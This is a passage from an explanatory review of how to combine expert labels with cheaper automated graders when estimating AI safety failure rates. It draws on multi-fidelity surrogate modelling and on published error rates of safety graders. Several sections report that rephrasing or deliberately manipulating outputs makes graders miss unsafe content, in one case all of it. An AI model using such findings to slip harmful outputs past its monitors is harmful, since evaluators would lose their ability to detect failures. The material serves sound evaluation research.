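In another, the target was a weighted average of a wing section's drag at three flight speeds. A target-only model with 150 full evaluations reached an r² of 0.937 with the true values. Using 100 full evaluations plus the drag at Mach 0.75 for 250 designs raised this slightly, to 0.957. When Toal instead used the drag at Mach 0.2 as the proxy, r² fell to 0.221 and the typical error was 16 times that of the target-only model. Having 50 fewer full evaluations is unlikely to explain such a large fall, so the proxy probably caused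 most of it. The drag at Mach 0.2 was one of the three parts of the target, but it was almost uncorrelated with the weighted average. A shortened safety benchmark could fail in the same way, even if every task in it comes from the full version.

Brunel, Balesdent and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs*, compared more than a dozen ways of combining simulations, including several based on co-Kriging. One of their problems was to predict the air pressure around a wing section from 30 detailed simulations and some simplified ones that ignored the air's viscosity. Raising the number of simplified simulations from 30 to 300 made one method worse and helped the others only marginally, if at all. The method that got worse fitted a single Kriging model to all the results, each labelled with the kind of simulation it came from. Most of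 the combined models in that comparison still beat the target-only models, which used just the detailed simulations. But with only 6 simulations of each kind, a target-only model had the lowest median error.

The same benchmark shows how much one method's performance can depend on the proxy. The method models the difference between the detailed and simplified simulations' results and adds it to the simplified result, which amounts to fixing ρ at 1. It came first in 84 of 90 runs when the simplified simulation used the same physics on a coarser grid, but was among the three worst methods in 72 of 90 when the simplified simulation ignored viscosity. The wing section and the detailed simulation were the same in both cases.

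### Confident predictions where nobody has checked

A wrong prediction does less damage if it comes with a wide margin of error, because the tester then knows to collect more target results. But the combined model can give a narrow margin even where it has no target results. In Forrester and colleagues' example, the estimated error fell almost to zero at every point with a proxy result, including the seven with no target result. The low estimate was justified there because the discrepancy was a straight line. However, a complicated discrepancy can look simple when a tester has seen it at only four points, and the error formula relies on how simple it looks.

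Cutajar and colleagues fitted an earlier nonlinear model to data in which one end of the curve had only points from the cheap source. The margin of error there should have been wide, but the model predicted an incorrect result with high confidence. They attribute this to overfitting. The earlier model fits the cheap source first and then freezes that fit, and some of the fitted settings came out orders of magnitude larger than expected. Their own model fits all sources together, and on the same data it followed the true curve with suitably wide margins of error. This is a single constructed example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But a safety tester could easily create the same conditions by having experts grade only short conversations and a cheaper grader score both short and long ones.

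Giannoukou and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the model's predictions by *bootstrapping*. They repeatedly draw new data sets at random from the existing cheap and expensive results, refit the whole model to each one, and measure how much its predictions vary. Each refit estimates ρ again, so the margin of error includes the uncertainty about ρ. It doesn't include errors from choosing the wrong kind of curve, and resampling can't supply expert grades for conversations that no expert has read.

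They also distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals, which other researchers sometimes confuse. A confidence interval covers the underlying value, such as the true failure rate at 30 turns. A prediction interval covers a new noisy measurement, such as the failure rate in another 50 expert-graded transcripts, so it is wider. A tester who checks the surrogate against a fresh batch of grades needs the prediction interval, because sampling noise alone can put the new rate outside the confidence interval even when the model is good.

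### When a search follows the proxy

Engineers often use surrogate models to search for the best design. In *Bayesian optimization*, the software fits a surrogate, uses it to choose the next point to test, adds the result to the data and repeats. A biased proxy can do more harm here than in a single prediction, because it also influences which points the software tests next.

Zanjani Foumani and colleagues demonstrate this with the Borehole function, a standard formula for the flow of water through a borehole. Each sample cost 1,000 units from the expensive source and 10 or 100 units from the four cheap sources, two of which were strongly biased. When the optimizer used all four cheap sources, it converged on an incorrect solution. Without the two biased sources, it found the correct solution at a lower cost than searching with the expensive source alone.

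Cost was no guide to which sources to drop, and the size of the error was not a clear guide either. The least accurate source cost 100 units per sample, as much as one of the two worth keeping. The second harmful source had a relative error of 1.54, not much above the 1.30 of the two useful ones.

Combining sources also worsened a search for the crystal compound with the lowest binding energy, which used one compute-heavy source of simulations and two lighter ones. Searches that used only the compute-heavy source came very close to the best compound. The combined search ended on a worse one because the lighter sources steered it in the wrong direction. It had looked efficient because it took no more samples in total and most of them came from the lighter sources. A search for the prompts that most often make a model misbehave could fail similarly, by collecting more and more prompts that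 only cause grading errors.

In both cases, the initial data already showed signs of the problem. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues' version of Kriging places data sources on a map, as it does categories, with similar ones close together. Before the search began, the map put the harmful sources far from the source being predicted, even with only 5 results from that source for Borehole and 15 for the crystals.

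## Deciding from a few paired results whether to use the proxy

In the Borehole and crystal searches, a few expensive results were enough to show which sources were harmful, so a tester with a few paired results may be able to spot a bad proxy before relying on it. Engineers have proposed several checks for this and tried some on thousands of artificial problems. Almost all the evidence in this section comes from that work, and the examples with graders are made up.

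### Five checks on the pairs

Suppose experts have measured a model's failure rate in six groups of transcripts, and two automated graders have scored the same groups. For now, assume that the experts' rates are exact.

| Group | Experts | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, English | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| Chat, Spanish | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| Chat, Chinese | 6% | 22% | 4% |
| Security, English | 18% | 18% | 19% |
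| Security, Spanish | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Security, Chinese | 22% | 22% | 18% |

The tester starts by plotting each grader's rates against the experts'. Grader A's points fall on two parallel lines, one for each topic, and grader B's form two loose clusters. A plot can also show a curved relationship or a single odd pair that would dominate a summary statistic. In a demonstration in *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026), the target function is a nonlinear combination of two proxies, though their correlations with it are only 0.64 and 0.42. A model that only rescales the proxy results, as Kennedy and O'Hagan's does, can't use all the information they contain about the target.

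The next step is to compute each grader's overall correlation with the experts. It is 0.20 for grader A and 0.94 for grader B, so a tester who stopped here would choose B.

Computing the correlation within each topic reverses that choice. For A it is exactly 1 in both topics, and for B it is about −0.2 in both. Grader B's scores show that the model fails more often on security questions than in chat, but they don't help identify which language has the higher failure rate within either topic.

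The tester then rescales the grader's rates if they are on a different scale, subtracts them from the experts' rates, and looks for a simple pattern in the differences. For A, the difference is −16 points for every chat group and zero for every security group, so two numbers describe it completely. For B, the differences are −3, +3, +2, −1, −3 and +4, with no obvious pattern for a surrogate model to learn.

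The last check is to hide one expert result at a time and predict it with and without the proxy. The tester keeps the grader's result for the hidden group, because it will be available when making real predictions. A simple target-only baseline is the experts' average for the other two languages in the same topic, which has a typical error of 2.4 points. To use a grader, the tester takes its rate for the hidden group and adds the average of the experts' rate minus the grader's in those other two languages. The typical error is then zero with grader A, whose correlation is only 0.20. With grader B it is 4.2 points, which is worse than the baseline even though grader B's correlation is 0.94.

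### Toal's guidelines

Toal turned the experiments described in the previous section into four conditions for spending part of a budget on a proxy:

- The squared correlation between proxy and target, r², is above 0.9, which means a correlation above about 0.95.
- More than 10% of the budget goes to cheap runs.
- Less than 80% of the budget goes to cheap runs.
- There are clearly more cheap results than costly ones.

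For the last condition he gives a formula. If f is the share of the budget spent on the proxy and c is the cost of a proxy run divided by the cost of a target run, then

f > 1.75/(1 + 1/c)

If a proxy run costs a tenth as much as a target run, f, the share of the budget spent on proxy runs, must be above 16%, which gives about 1.9 proxy results for every target result. If a proxy run costs half as much, f must be above 58%, which gives about 2.8. When an unfamiliar problem doesn't meet all four conditions, Toal recommends using the target-only model.

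The correlation threshold is conservative. In one of his checks, which uses an earlier project on a compressor rotor, r² between the coarse and fine simulations was 0.87 for efficiency and 0.85 for airflow, both below the threshold. The combined model still did much better than the target-only model in cross-validation, with an r² of 0.93 for efficiency compared with 0.67.

The support for the 10% minimum is weaker. In the wing-section problem, replacing one or five of the 150 full evaluations with cheap ones lowered r² from 0.937 to about 0.89. Five larger replacements, of between 15 and 50 evaluations, raised it to between 0.94 and 0.97, but one of them had a larger typical error than the baseline. The minimum also makes little sense for a very cheap grader. If an expert label costs $10 and an automated one costs a cent, a tester with a $1,000 budget would need 10,000 automated labels to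 reach the minimum, even if 1,000 would be almost as useful.

Toal worked out these guidelines using the true correlation between each pair of functions, which he could calculate because he had the formulas. He acknowledges that a designer would have to estimate the correlation from a limited sample.

### Proxies that are accurate only in places

Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2022), in *Bifidelity Surrogate Modelling*, found that a cheap source can be valuable if it is often accurate locally, even when its overall accuracy is fairly low. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this because they usually made the cheap function by changing the expensive one in the same way everywhere, so it was equally accurate throughout. Andrés-Thió and colleagues instead distorted a function only near certain inputs or output values, which left it accurate elsewhere.

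Where the proxy results come from also matters. The same three researchers show this in a tutorial, *Methodology and Challenges of Surrogate Modelling Methods for Multi-fidelity Expensive Black-box Problems* (2024), which maps the elevation of Australia and the surrounding sea floor using 25 exact measurements and 50 entries from inaccurate records. Adding the 50 entries reduced the error when they were spread over the whole map but increased it when they all came from land above sea level, even though the records were no less accurate. A safety tester could make the same mistake by running a grader only on English transcripts, or only on transcripts that a filter had already flagged.

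The tutorial also shows that a proxy can be bad for prediction but good for search. A crude map based only on the elevations of Australia's capital cities made predictions across the country worse. But it helped the software find high ground almost immediately, because Canberra is the only high capital and is near the country's highest mountains. Similarly, a grader that is useless for estimating failure rates could still help find the worst prompts.

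### A rule tested on thousands of problems

A later study by the same team, *Characterising harmful data sources when constructing multi-fidelity surrogate models* (2024), tested which checks work with only a small sample. It assumes that the tester already has both high-fidelity and low-fidelity results and can't get more of either. The only choice is whether to fit a Kriging model to the high-fidelity results or a co-Kriging model to both sets. Toal instead asked whether to give up some high-fidelity results in order to get low-fidelity ones.

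They began with more than 200 pairs of functions from earlier papers and over 80,000 that they generated. Removing pairs that were too similar left 312, and they added nine from a simulator of a solar power plant. They tested each of these 321 pairs with 30 combinations of sample sizes, ranging from 2 to 20 results per input variable for the target function and 4 to 20 for its proxy, which made 9,630 test problems.

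For each problem, they drew 40 sets of samples, fitted both models to each set, and measured how well each model's predictions correlated with the true function at many points. They counted a model as a good choice if a statistical test suggested that it was probably at least as accurate as the other, within a tiny margin. Both models could therefore be good choices for the same problem.

Always using the cheap source was a good choice in 61.8% of the problems and a bad one in the other 38% or so. Always ignoring it was a good choice in 61.0%. Andrés-Thió and colleagues chose the problems for variety, so the 38% doesn't measure how often proxies do harm in practice.

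They also looked at which statistics helped predict the better choice. The ratio of expensive to cheap results was the most informative, and several measures of how the two sources relate also helped. The number of cheap results was almost useless, as were properties of the cheap source alone, such as how bumpy its surface was.

One of these is *local correlation*. They calculate the correlation between the two sources within a sphere around each sampled point, giving more weight to nearby points. They then record the share of sampled points where this correlation reaches a given level. The sphere has to be large to contain enough results. With two input variables, its radius is 45% of the distance between opposite corners of the input space, and with ten it is 85%.

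Their rule has three steps. The counts below are for the 6,500 problems left after they removed near-duplicates.

1. Ignore the cheap source if there are at least 18 costly results per input variable, if there are as many costly results as cheap ones, or if the local correlation reaches 0.4 at no more than 70% of the points. This step settled 2,477 problems and made a good choice in 87.8% of them.
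2. Otherwise, use the cheap source if the local correlation reaches 0.95 at half of the points or more, or if a linear function of the inputs explains at least 40% of the variation in the difference between the sources. This settled 2,503 problems, with a good choice in 81.6%.
3. Otherwise, use the cheap source only if there are at most five costly results per input variable. This leaves 1,520 problems, and the overall figures imply a good choice in about 71% of them.

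The full rule made a good choice in 81.4% of the problems. A simpler rule, which uses the proxy whenever the overall correlation is at least 0.7, did so in 75.0%. The simpler rule achieved most of the full rule's improvement over always using or always ignoring the proxy. The 0.7 is probably a squared correlation, since Andrés-Thió and colleagues compare it directly with Toal's 0.9.

The sample-size limits in the opening step had strong support within the benchmark. The target-only model was a good choice in 95% of problems with at least 18 target results per variable, and in 93% of problems with equal numbers of proxy and target results. Andrés-Thió and colleagues recommend at least 2.5 times as many proxy results as target results, but the ratio needed may depend on the type of problem. Brunel and colleagues found that, when the two sources were highly correlated, some models that combined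 them beat target-only models even with equal numbers of results from each.

The 81.4% figure is probably too high for a new problem, because the researchers took the cut-offs from graphs of the same benchmark they used to score the rule. They also averaged each statistic over 40 sets of samples. A tester has only one set, so the local correlation could easily fall on the wrong side of a cut-off by chance.

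### Why benefit was easier to recognise than harm

Andrés-Thió and colleagues trained one classifier to predict when the target-only model would be a good choice and another to predict when the combined model would be. The first was right 77.4% of the time and the second 70.2%. They also mapped the problems by their statistics. Problems where ignoring the cheap source was a mistake mostly clustered in one region, but those where using it was a mistake were mixed with many where using it did no harm. The target-only model did well on nearly all the problems in that mixed region, so it was the safer choice there.

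This may be partly because a poor proxy has unpredictable effects. In some of Toal's experiments, the same poor proxy got a large weight in one sample and a small weight in another.

Andrés-Thió and colleagues conclude that one should use a cheap source only after establishing that it will help, but the last step of their own rule accepts a doubtful source when costly results are very scarce. That exception fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which a biased grader helped most when there were few human labels.

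### How little ten pairs reveal

A safety tester may have ten paired results or fewer. To find the margin of error for a correlation r calculated from n pairs, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which the errors are close to normally distributed:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.8 from 10 pairs, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. This corresponds to an interval of 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation.

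| Number of pairs | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

With 10 pairs, r² could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.90. A proxy with an r² of 0.12 would have made predictions worse in every one of Toal's experiments, while one with an r² of 0.90 would just about satisfy his guideline. To be confident from 10 pairs that r² is above 0.9, a tester would need to measure a correlation of about 0.99.

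Correlations within regions are even less certain. If the 10 pairs split evenly between two topics, each correlation comes from five pairs, and a measured 0.8 is consistent with no relationship. This is a serious problem for a tester trying to identify a proxy that is accurate only in some regions.

The intervals also assume that the pairs are independent. Ten models from two developers may behave similarly and so provide less information than ten unrelated models. If a tester tries several graders on the same ten pairs and keeps the one with the highest correlation, some of that correlation will be due to chance.

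The held-out comparison is also limited by the small number of pairs. Suppose adding the proxy reduces the error for 7 out of 10 hidden results. If the proxy were equally likely to help or hurt each time, it would still help 7 or more times in 17% of such comparisons. It would help nine or more times in only about 1% of them, but a useful proxy may not help that consistently. These percentages are rough because the ten predictions share most of their data and so aren't independent.

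### Noisy yes-or-no labels

Safety testers can use the same five checks, but they shouldn't copy the numerical cut-offs. Those cut-offs come from noise-free simulators and test functions, whose inputs are continuous quantities such as angles and lengths.

Noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect proxy. Suppose true failure rates across languages average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a flawless grader has scored thousands of transcripts in each language. If experts have graded a separate 50 transcripts per language, the expected correlation between the two sets of rates is about 0.77, or an r² of 0.59. A tester who required an r² of either 0.7 or 0.9 would reject this perfect grader. With 200 expert labels per language, the correlation would rise to about 0.92, or an r² of 0.85, which is still below Toal's guideline.

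Calculating the correlation between individual verdicts causes a different problem, because the result depends on how common unsafe outputs are as well as on the grader's error rates. The grader from the earlier sections, which catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones, has a correlation of 0.60 with the truth when 10% of outputs are unsafe. With the same error rates, the correlation drops to 0.25 when 1% are unsafe.

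Some of the other cut-offs have no obvious equivalent. Because topics have no natural distance between them, a tester can't draw a sphere around one, and it's unclear what "18 results per input variable" would mean when the input is a language or a model. The natural substitute for a region is a group of transcripts that share a topic, language or model. The checks then become:

1. Choose transcripts at random within each group and have both the experts and the grader label them. For each group, count how often both call a transcript unsafe, only the experts do, only the grader does, or neither does. Then plot the grader's rate against the experts' rate, with a margin of error for each group.
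2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of group rates. Compare it with the highest value that the noise would allow, as in the example above.
3. Look for groups in which the relationship between the grader's verdicts and the experts' is different. With few labels per group, fit one regression to all of them instead of calculating a separate correlation for each.
4. Check whether the differences between the grader's and experts' rates have a simple pattern, such as one offset for all groups or one for each topic.
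5. Hide all the expert labels for one group at a time, and predict that group's failure rate with and without the grader.

A simple regression for this purpose is

log-odds(experts say unsafe) = a + b × (1 if the grader flags it, otherwise 0) + u(group)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe". The term u(group) is a separate shift for each group, and the software pulls the shifts for groups with few labels towards the average. If all the shifts are close to zero, a single correction may work everywhere. If they are large and follow no pattern, the tester has little reason to trust the grader in a group that experts haven't checked. The tester can also let b vary between groups, but that takes more data. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a more general framework of this kind for automated graders, with tests for whether a grader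 favours particular models and ways to tell systematic bias from random disagreement.

Small samples also limit these checks. In the running example, 50 expert labels gave the measured bias a standard error of about 4 points. With 50 labels per group, the difference in bias between two groups has a standard error of about 6 points, so a tester couldn't reliably distinguish a group in which the grader adds 2 points from one in which it adds 8.

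In the held-out comparison, the hidden group's expert rate is noisy too. On average, this noise adds the same amount to the squared error with and without the grader, so the comparison remains fair. This holds only if the grader's rate for the hidden group comes from different transcripts. If both rates come from the same 50 transcripts and those happen to contain unusually many failures, both will be too high, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.

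## Measuring the errors of an automated grader

An automated safety grader can miss an unsafe output, which lowers the reported failure rate, or wrongly flag a safe one, which raises it. A tester therefore needs to know how common each mistake is. The evidence in this section comes from tests of automated graders on the outputs of AI models, apart from some algebra and a few made-up examples.

### Two error rates and the bias they produce

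If we treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, the *catch rate*, c, is the share of unsafe outputs that the grader flags. The *false flag rate*, f, is the share of safe outputs that it flags. For a model that is unsafe in a share t of its outputs, the grader flags c of the unsafe ones and f of the rest:

reported rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Subtracting the true rate, t, gives the earlier formula for the proxy bias:

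bias = f × (1 − t) − (1 − c) × t

The bias is zero when t = f/(f + 1 − c). For the grader in the running example, with c = 80% and f = 8%, that happens at a true rate of about 29%.

The first formula also simplifies to f + (c − f) × t. A perfectly safe model therefore gets a reported rate of f, and each extra percentage point of true failures adds only c − f percentage points to the reported rate. If c and f are equal, the reported rate is f no matter how safe the model is.

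A tester needs four counts to calculate c and f. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, reports all four. Annotators who couldn't see the grader's verdicts labelled 500 outputs.

| | Grader says safe | Grader says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The catch rate is 183/186, or 98%, and the false flag rate is 43/314, or 14%. The grader labels 45.2% of the outputs unsafe, while people label 37.2% unsafe, so the bias is 8 percentage points.

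A grader's error rates can mislead if they use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a grader with two safety experts on 270 outputs. The grader missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged about 10 safe outputs. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but it divides both counts by all 270 outputs instead of dividing the misses by the number of unsafe outputs and the false flags by the number of safe ones. Its other figures imply that the experts found about 195 unsafe outputs and 75 safe ones, which makes both error rates about 13%. If a tester applied the published rates to another model whose outputs are unsafe 2% of the time, they would expect the grader to flag about 5% of its outputs. With the corrected rates, they would expect about 15%.

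### Why the bias changes from model to model

As the running example showed, the bias changes with the true rate even if c and f stay the same, though that alone doesn't change the ranking. The error rates can also differ between models, because they depend on the outputs as well as on the grader. One model's failures may be blunt and easy to spot, while another's may consist of a harmful detail in a long, polite answer. The same grader with the same prompt will probably miss more of the polite model's failures. In this made-up example, that is enough to reverse the ranking:

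| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 6% | 9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| False flag rate | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe outputs flagged, per 1,000 outputs | 54 | 45 |
| Safe outputs flagged, per 1,000 outputs | 19 | 18 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Model B fails 1.5 times as often as model A but looks safer. It would look safer whenever the grader's catch rate for B was below about 61%. Grading more outputs only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the reported rates differ by 2.7 standard errors, so B would appear significantly safer in an ordinary significance test.

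Correcting the reported rates doesn't help if the tester assumes the same c and f for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction can rank the two models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. This happened in a case study with real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions.

The tester needs human labels for each model to notice the problem, and enough of the labeled outputs must be unsafe. If experts label 200 randomly chosen outputs from model A, only about 12 will be unsafe, so the estimated catch rate will have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

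A grader's bias can also differ between two versions of the same model. *SARSteer* argues that because its grader flags too much, the method's true benefit is, if anything, larger than measured. That follows if c and f are the same with and without the method. But many of the false flags came from safe responses that merely mentioned a harmful topic. If the method changes how often the model writes such responses, it also changes the false flag rate, and the measured benefit could be too large or too small.

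Tests of general-purpose graders suggest that such differences are common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the effect of an answer's length on its score varied between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's models may not work for another's. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five language models graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. Three different models came first, depending on the grader. One of them, Qwen, tied for first under its own grading, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. On another benchmark, MindEval, four of the five graders produced the same ranking, possibly because its more specific grading instructions left less room for differences in style.

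### What a high rate of agreement can hide

Developers often validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. If misses and false flags are both counted as shares of all outputs, then

agreement = 1 − (false flags + misses)

bias = false flags − misses

Agreement depends on the grader's total number of mistakes, whereas bias depends on the difference between how many safe outputs it marks unsafe and how many unsafe outputs it marks safe. In the check of 500 outputs above, agreement was 90.8% and the grader overstated the unsafe rate by 8 points. In the check of 270, agreement was 86.7% and the grader understated the rate by 6 points. Even in the made-up example of a reversal, the grader agrees with experts on 97.5% of model A's outputs and 93.7% of model B's.

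Dorner and colleagues prove that an agreement rate of r is compatible with a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. One model's rate could be too high by that much and another's too low, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 points at 95% agreement. The best models often differ by only a few points on a benchmark, so a tester would need agreement above 99% for every model to guarantee their order. This is a worst case, and a grader whose mistakes are similar across models can rank them correctly with much lower agreement. In practice, though, graders on MT-Bench agreed with experts 85% of the time and still didn't consistently preserve the order of the best models.

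In Dorner and colleagues' example of a complete reversal, a judge model's answers serve as the key for grading models that answer correctly every question the judge does, and some it gets wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the yes-or-no questions and three better models are right on 85%, 90% and 95%. Graded against the judge's answers, the three models score 95%, 90% and 85%, which reverses their true order.

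The example is less artificial than it looks, since earlier studies found that a better classifier usually gets right most of what a worse one does, plus more. Dorner and colleagues illustrate the problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4, which scored 84%, to judge Claude Sonnet and fictitious better versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79%, to judge the ten models that led the benchmark in July 2024. Its judgments changed the ranking a lot but didn't completely reverse it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a tester uses.

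Safety graders usually judge whether an output is harmful rather than mark answers against a key. They could still fail similarly if a more capable model produced harmful content that was too technical for them to recognise.

### Safety graders against human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety graders on 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them unsafe. The last column of the table shows the formula above applied to the graders' error rates.

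| Grader | Accuracy | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs wrongly flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 12% | 22% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 10% | 12% |

ShieldGemma was the least accurate, yet its estimate would come closest to the true failure rate, because false flags distort the estimate far more than misses do when failures are rare. It would be a poor choice for finding unsafe outputs, since it misses half of them. All these rates are rough. For example, a false flag rate of 12% is 6 out of 50, which is consistent with anything from about 6% to 24%.

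Eiras and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the outputs in other styles while keeping their meaning. Human annotators gave the rewritten outputs almost exactly the same labels. But when the outputs read like stories, the miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard's miss rate fell slightly, but its false flag rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four graders slightly more accurate. For a model that is unsafe 10% of the time, the HarmBench classifier's error rates imply that it would flag about 29% of outputs in the original style and 19% in the storytelling style. A developer could mistake that drop for a large safety improvement.

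The graders did much worse on outputs manipulated to mislead them. Under the worst of the three manipulations for each grader, the miss rate rose from 2% to 100% for WildGuard, from 50% to 90% for ShieldGemma, from 4% to 28% for Llama Guard and from 12% to 24% for the HarmBench classifier. A stronger version of one manipulation raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 94%. WildGuard had been the most accurate grader on ordinary outputs, so a tester couldn't have predicted its failure from the table above.

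*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It tested four safety graders against 6,642 human labels of outputs from four models, which had received harmful requests either directly or through an automated attack. On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model produced the output. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model.

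These numbers come only from outputs that another automated grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because the researchers limited human labeling to those outputs to save money. This selection removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade correctly, and left many cases that had already misled one grader, so the numbers don't mean that safety graders are usually no better than a coin flip. The selection also removed every harmful output that StrongREJECT had missed. A tester who labels only flagged outputs can learn how many of the flags are correct, but not how many failures the grader misses.

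The same paper shows how false flags add up when a tester samples many outputs for each request and counts an attack as successful if the grader flags any of them. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, independently each time. If a model gives 100 safe answers to a request, there is a 63% chance that the grader will flag at least one. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for the share of flags that people confirmed.

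Using several graders didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On outputs where all the other graders were wrong, one grader's accuracy dropped to 17%.

### Languages, topics and agents

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked GPT-4o's grading on 300 outputs in ten languages. GPT-4o flagged 150 as unsafe and people flagged 136, a net difference of about 5 percentage points. These totals don't give the error rates, because 14 false flags and no misses would produce the same difference as 44 false flags and 30 misses. About half of the checked outputs were unsafe, compared with 3% to 22% in the main evaluation, so GPT-4o's bias in the main evaluation could be quite different. For the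 languages with the least training data, people labelled machine translations into English, which made the human labels less reliable where a grader might need the most checking.

A grader's accuracy also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders were better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Much of its analysis uses no human labels and instead measures whether graders agree with themselves and with each other. When two graders disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

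People also find some outputs hard to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 outputs and, after settling their disagreements, classed only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label in 103 cases and Llama Guard in 102, or about 78% and 77%. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on a random sample, because the 240 deliberately included a high share of outputs on which automated graders had disagreed. The other 108 outputs were ambiguous or only partly harmful, so a tester has to decide how to count such cases before calculating an error rate.

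Long transcripts from AI agents pose a different grading problem. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a project at the research organisation RAND, used language models to edit agent transcripts so that they either broke or satisfied a set of rules. People reviewed the edits, and four graders then judged 16 transcripts of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81% accurate overall, but Opus missed 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the acceptable transcripts, while Gemini missed 12.5% and wrongly flagged 25%. At those error rates, if an agent broke the rules in 10% of its transcripts, Opus would flag about 12.5% of all its transcripts and Gemini about 31%. Opus missed only 5 of 16 violations and Gemini 2 of 16, so another sample could easily give a different result.

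The RAND team also changed responses in ways that should not affect a verdict. On responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the graders' average accuracy was between 50% and 62% after changes to spacing or indentation, and 72% after paraphrasing. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, the graders did worse after paraphrasing than after layout changes. Each test started from only ten responses, so these tests are better for finding possible weaknesses than for estimating error rates.

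### How the prompt changes a grader's errors

A different RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller errors on a larger sample. It compared automated scores with human grades for 596 HarmBench responses. Three people graded each response, giving a total between 0 and 3. With a single plain set of grading instructions, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 points. Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, had an average error of 34.6%.

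But GPT-4.1 did worse than Prometheus with other prompts. Its error rose to 43.6% when a language model rewrote the grading instructions in more detail, and to 46.9% after automatic prompt optimisation. The optimisation used synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real responses closely enough. A tester who changes a grader's prompt should therefore measure its errors again, even if the model is the same. An average error of 9.8% also doesn't measure the grader's bias, since it ignores whether each score was too high or too low.

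In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) changed only the examples in a grader's prompt and compared its verdicts with human labels for the same 200 answers from each of two datasets. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. Its prompt included four worked examples, each labelled "Yes" or "No".

With two "Yes" and two "No" examples, the grader's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", it was 29.5 points too high on one dataset and 19.5 points too high on the other. Three "No" examples and one "Yes" did not lower the rate correspondingly. The researchers tried only one set of examples with each kind of imbalance, and the set with three "Yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. That mix is less likely to explain the higher rate because a separate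 comparison using single examples found more acceptances after a "Yes" example.

The error counts again show that a grader's bias can change a lot while its agreement changes little. On the first dataset, with mostly "No" examples, the grader wrongly accepted 33 answers and wrongly rejected 30. Agreement was only 68.5%, but the mistakes nearly cancelled, leaving a bias of 1.5 points. With mostly "Yes" examples, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. Agreement fell by 5 points, while the bias grew to 29.5 points.

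This experiment did not involve safety grading, and it's unclear what direction the effect would take there. Too many "Yes" examples might hide failures if "Yes" means an output is safe, or create false alarms if it means the output is unsafe. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over several sets of them, which takes few resources.

### OpenAI's human check of its graders

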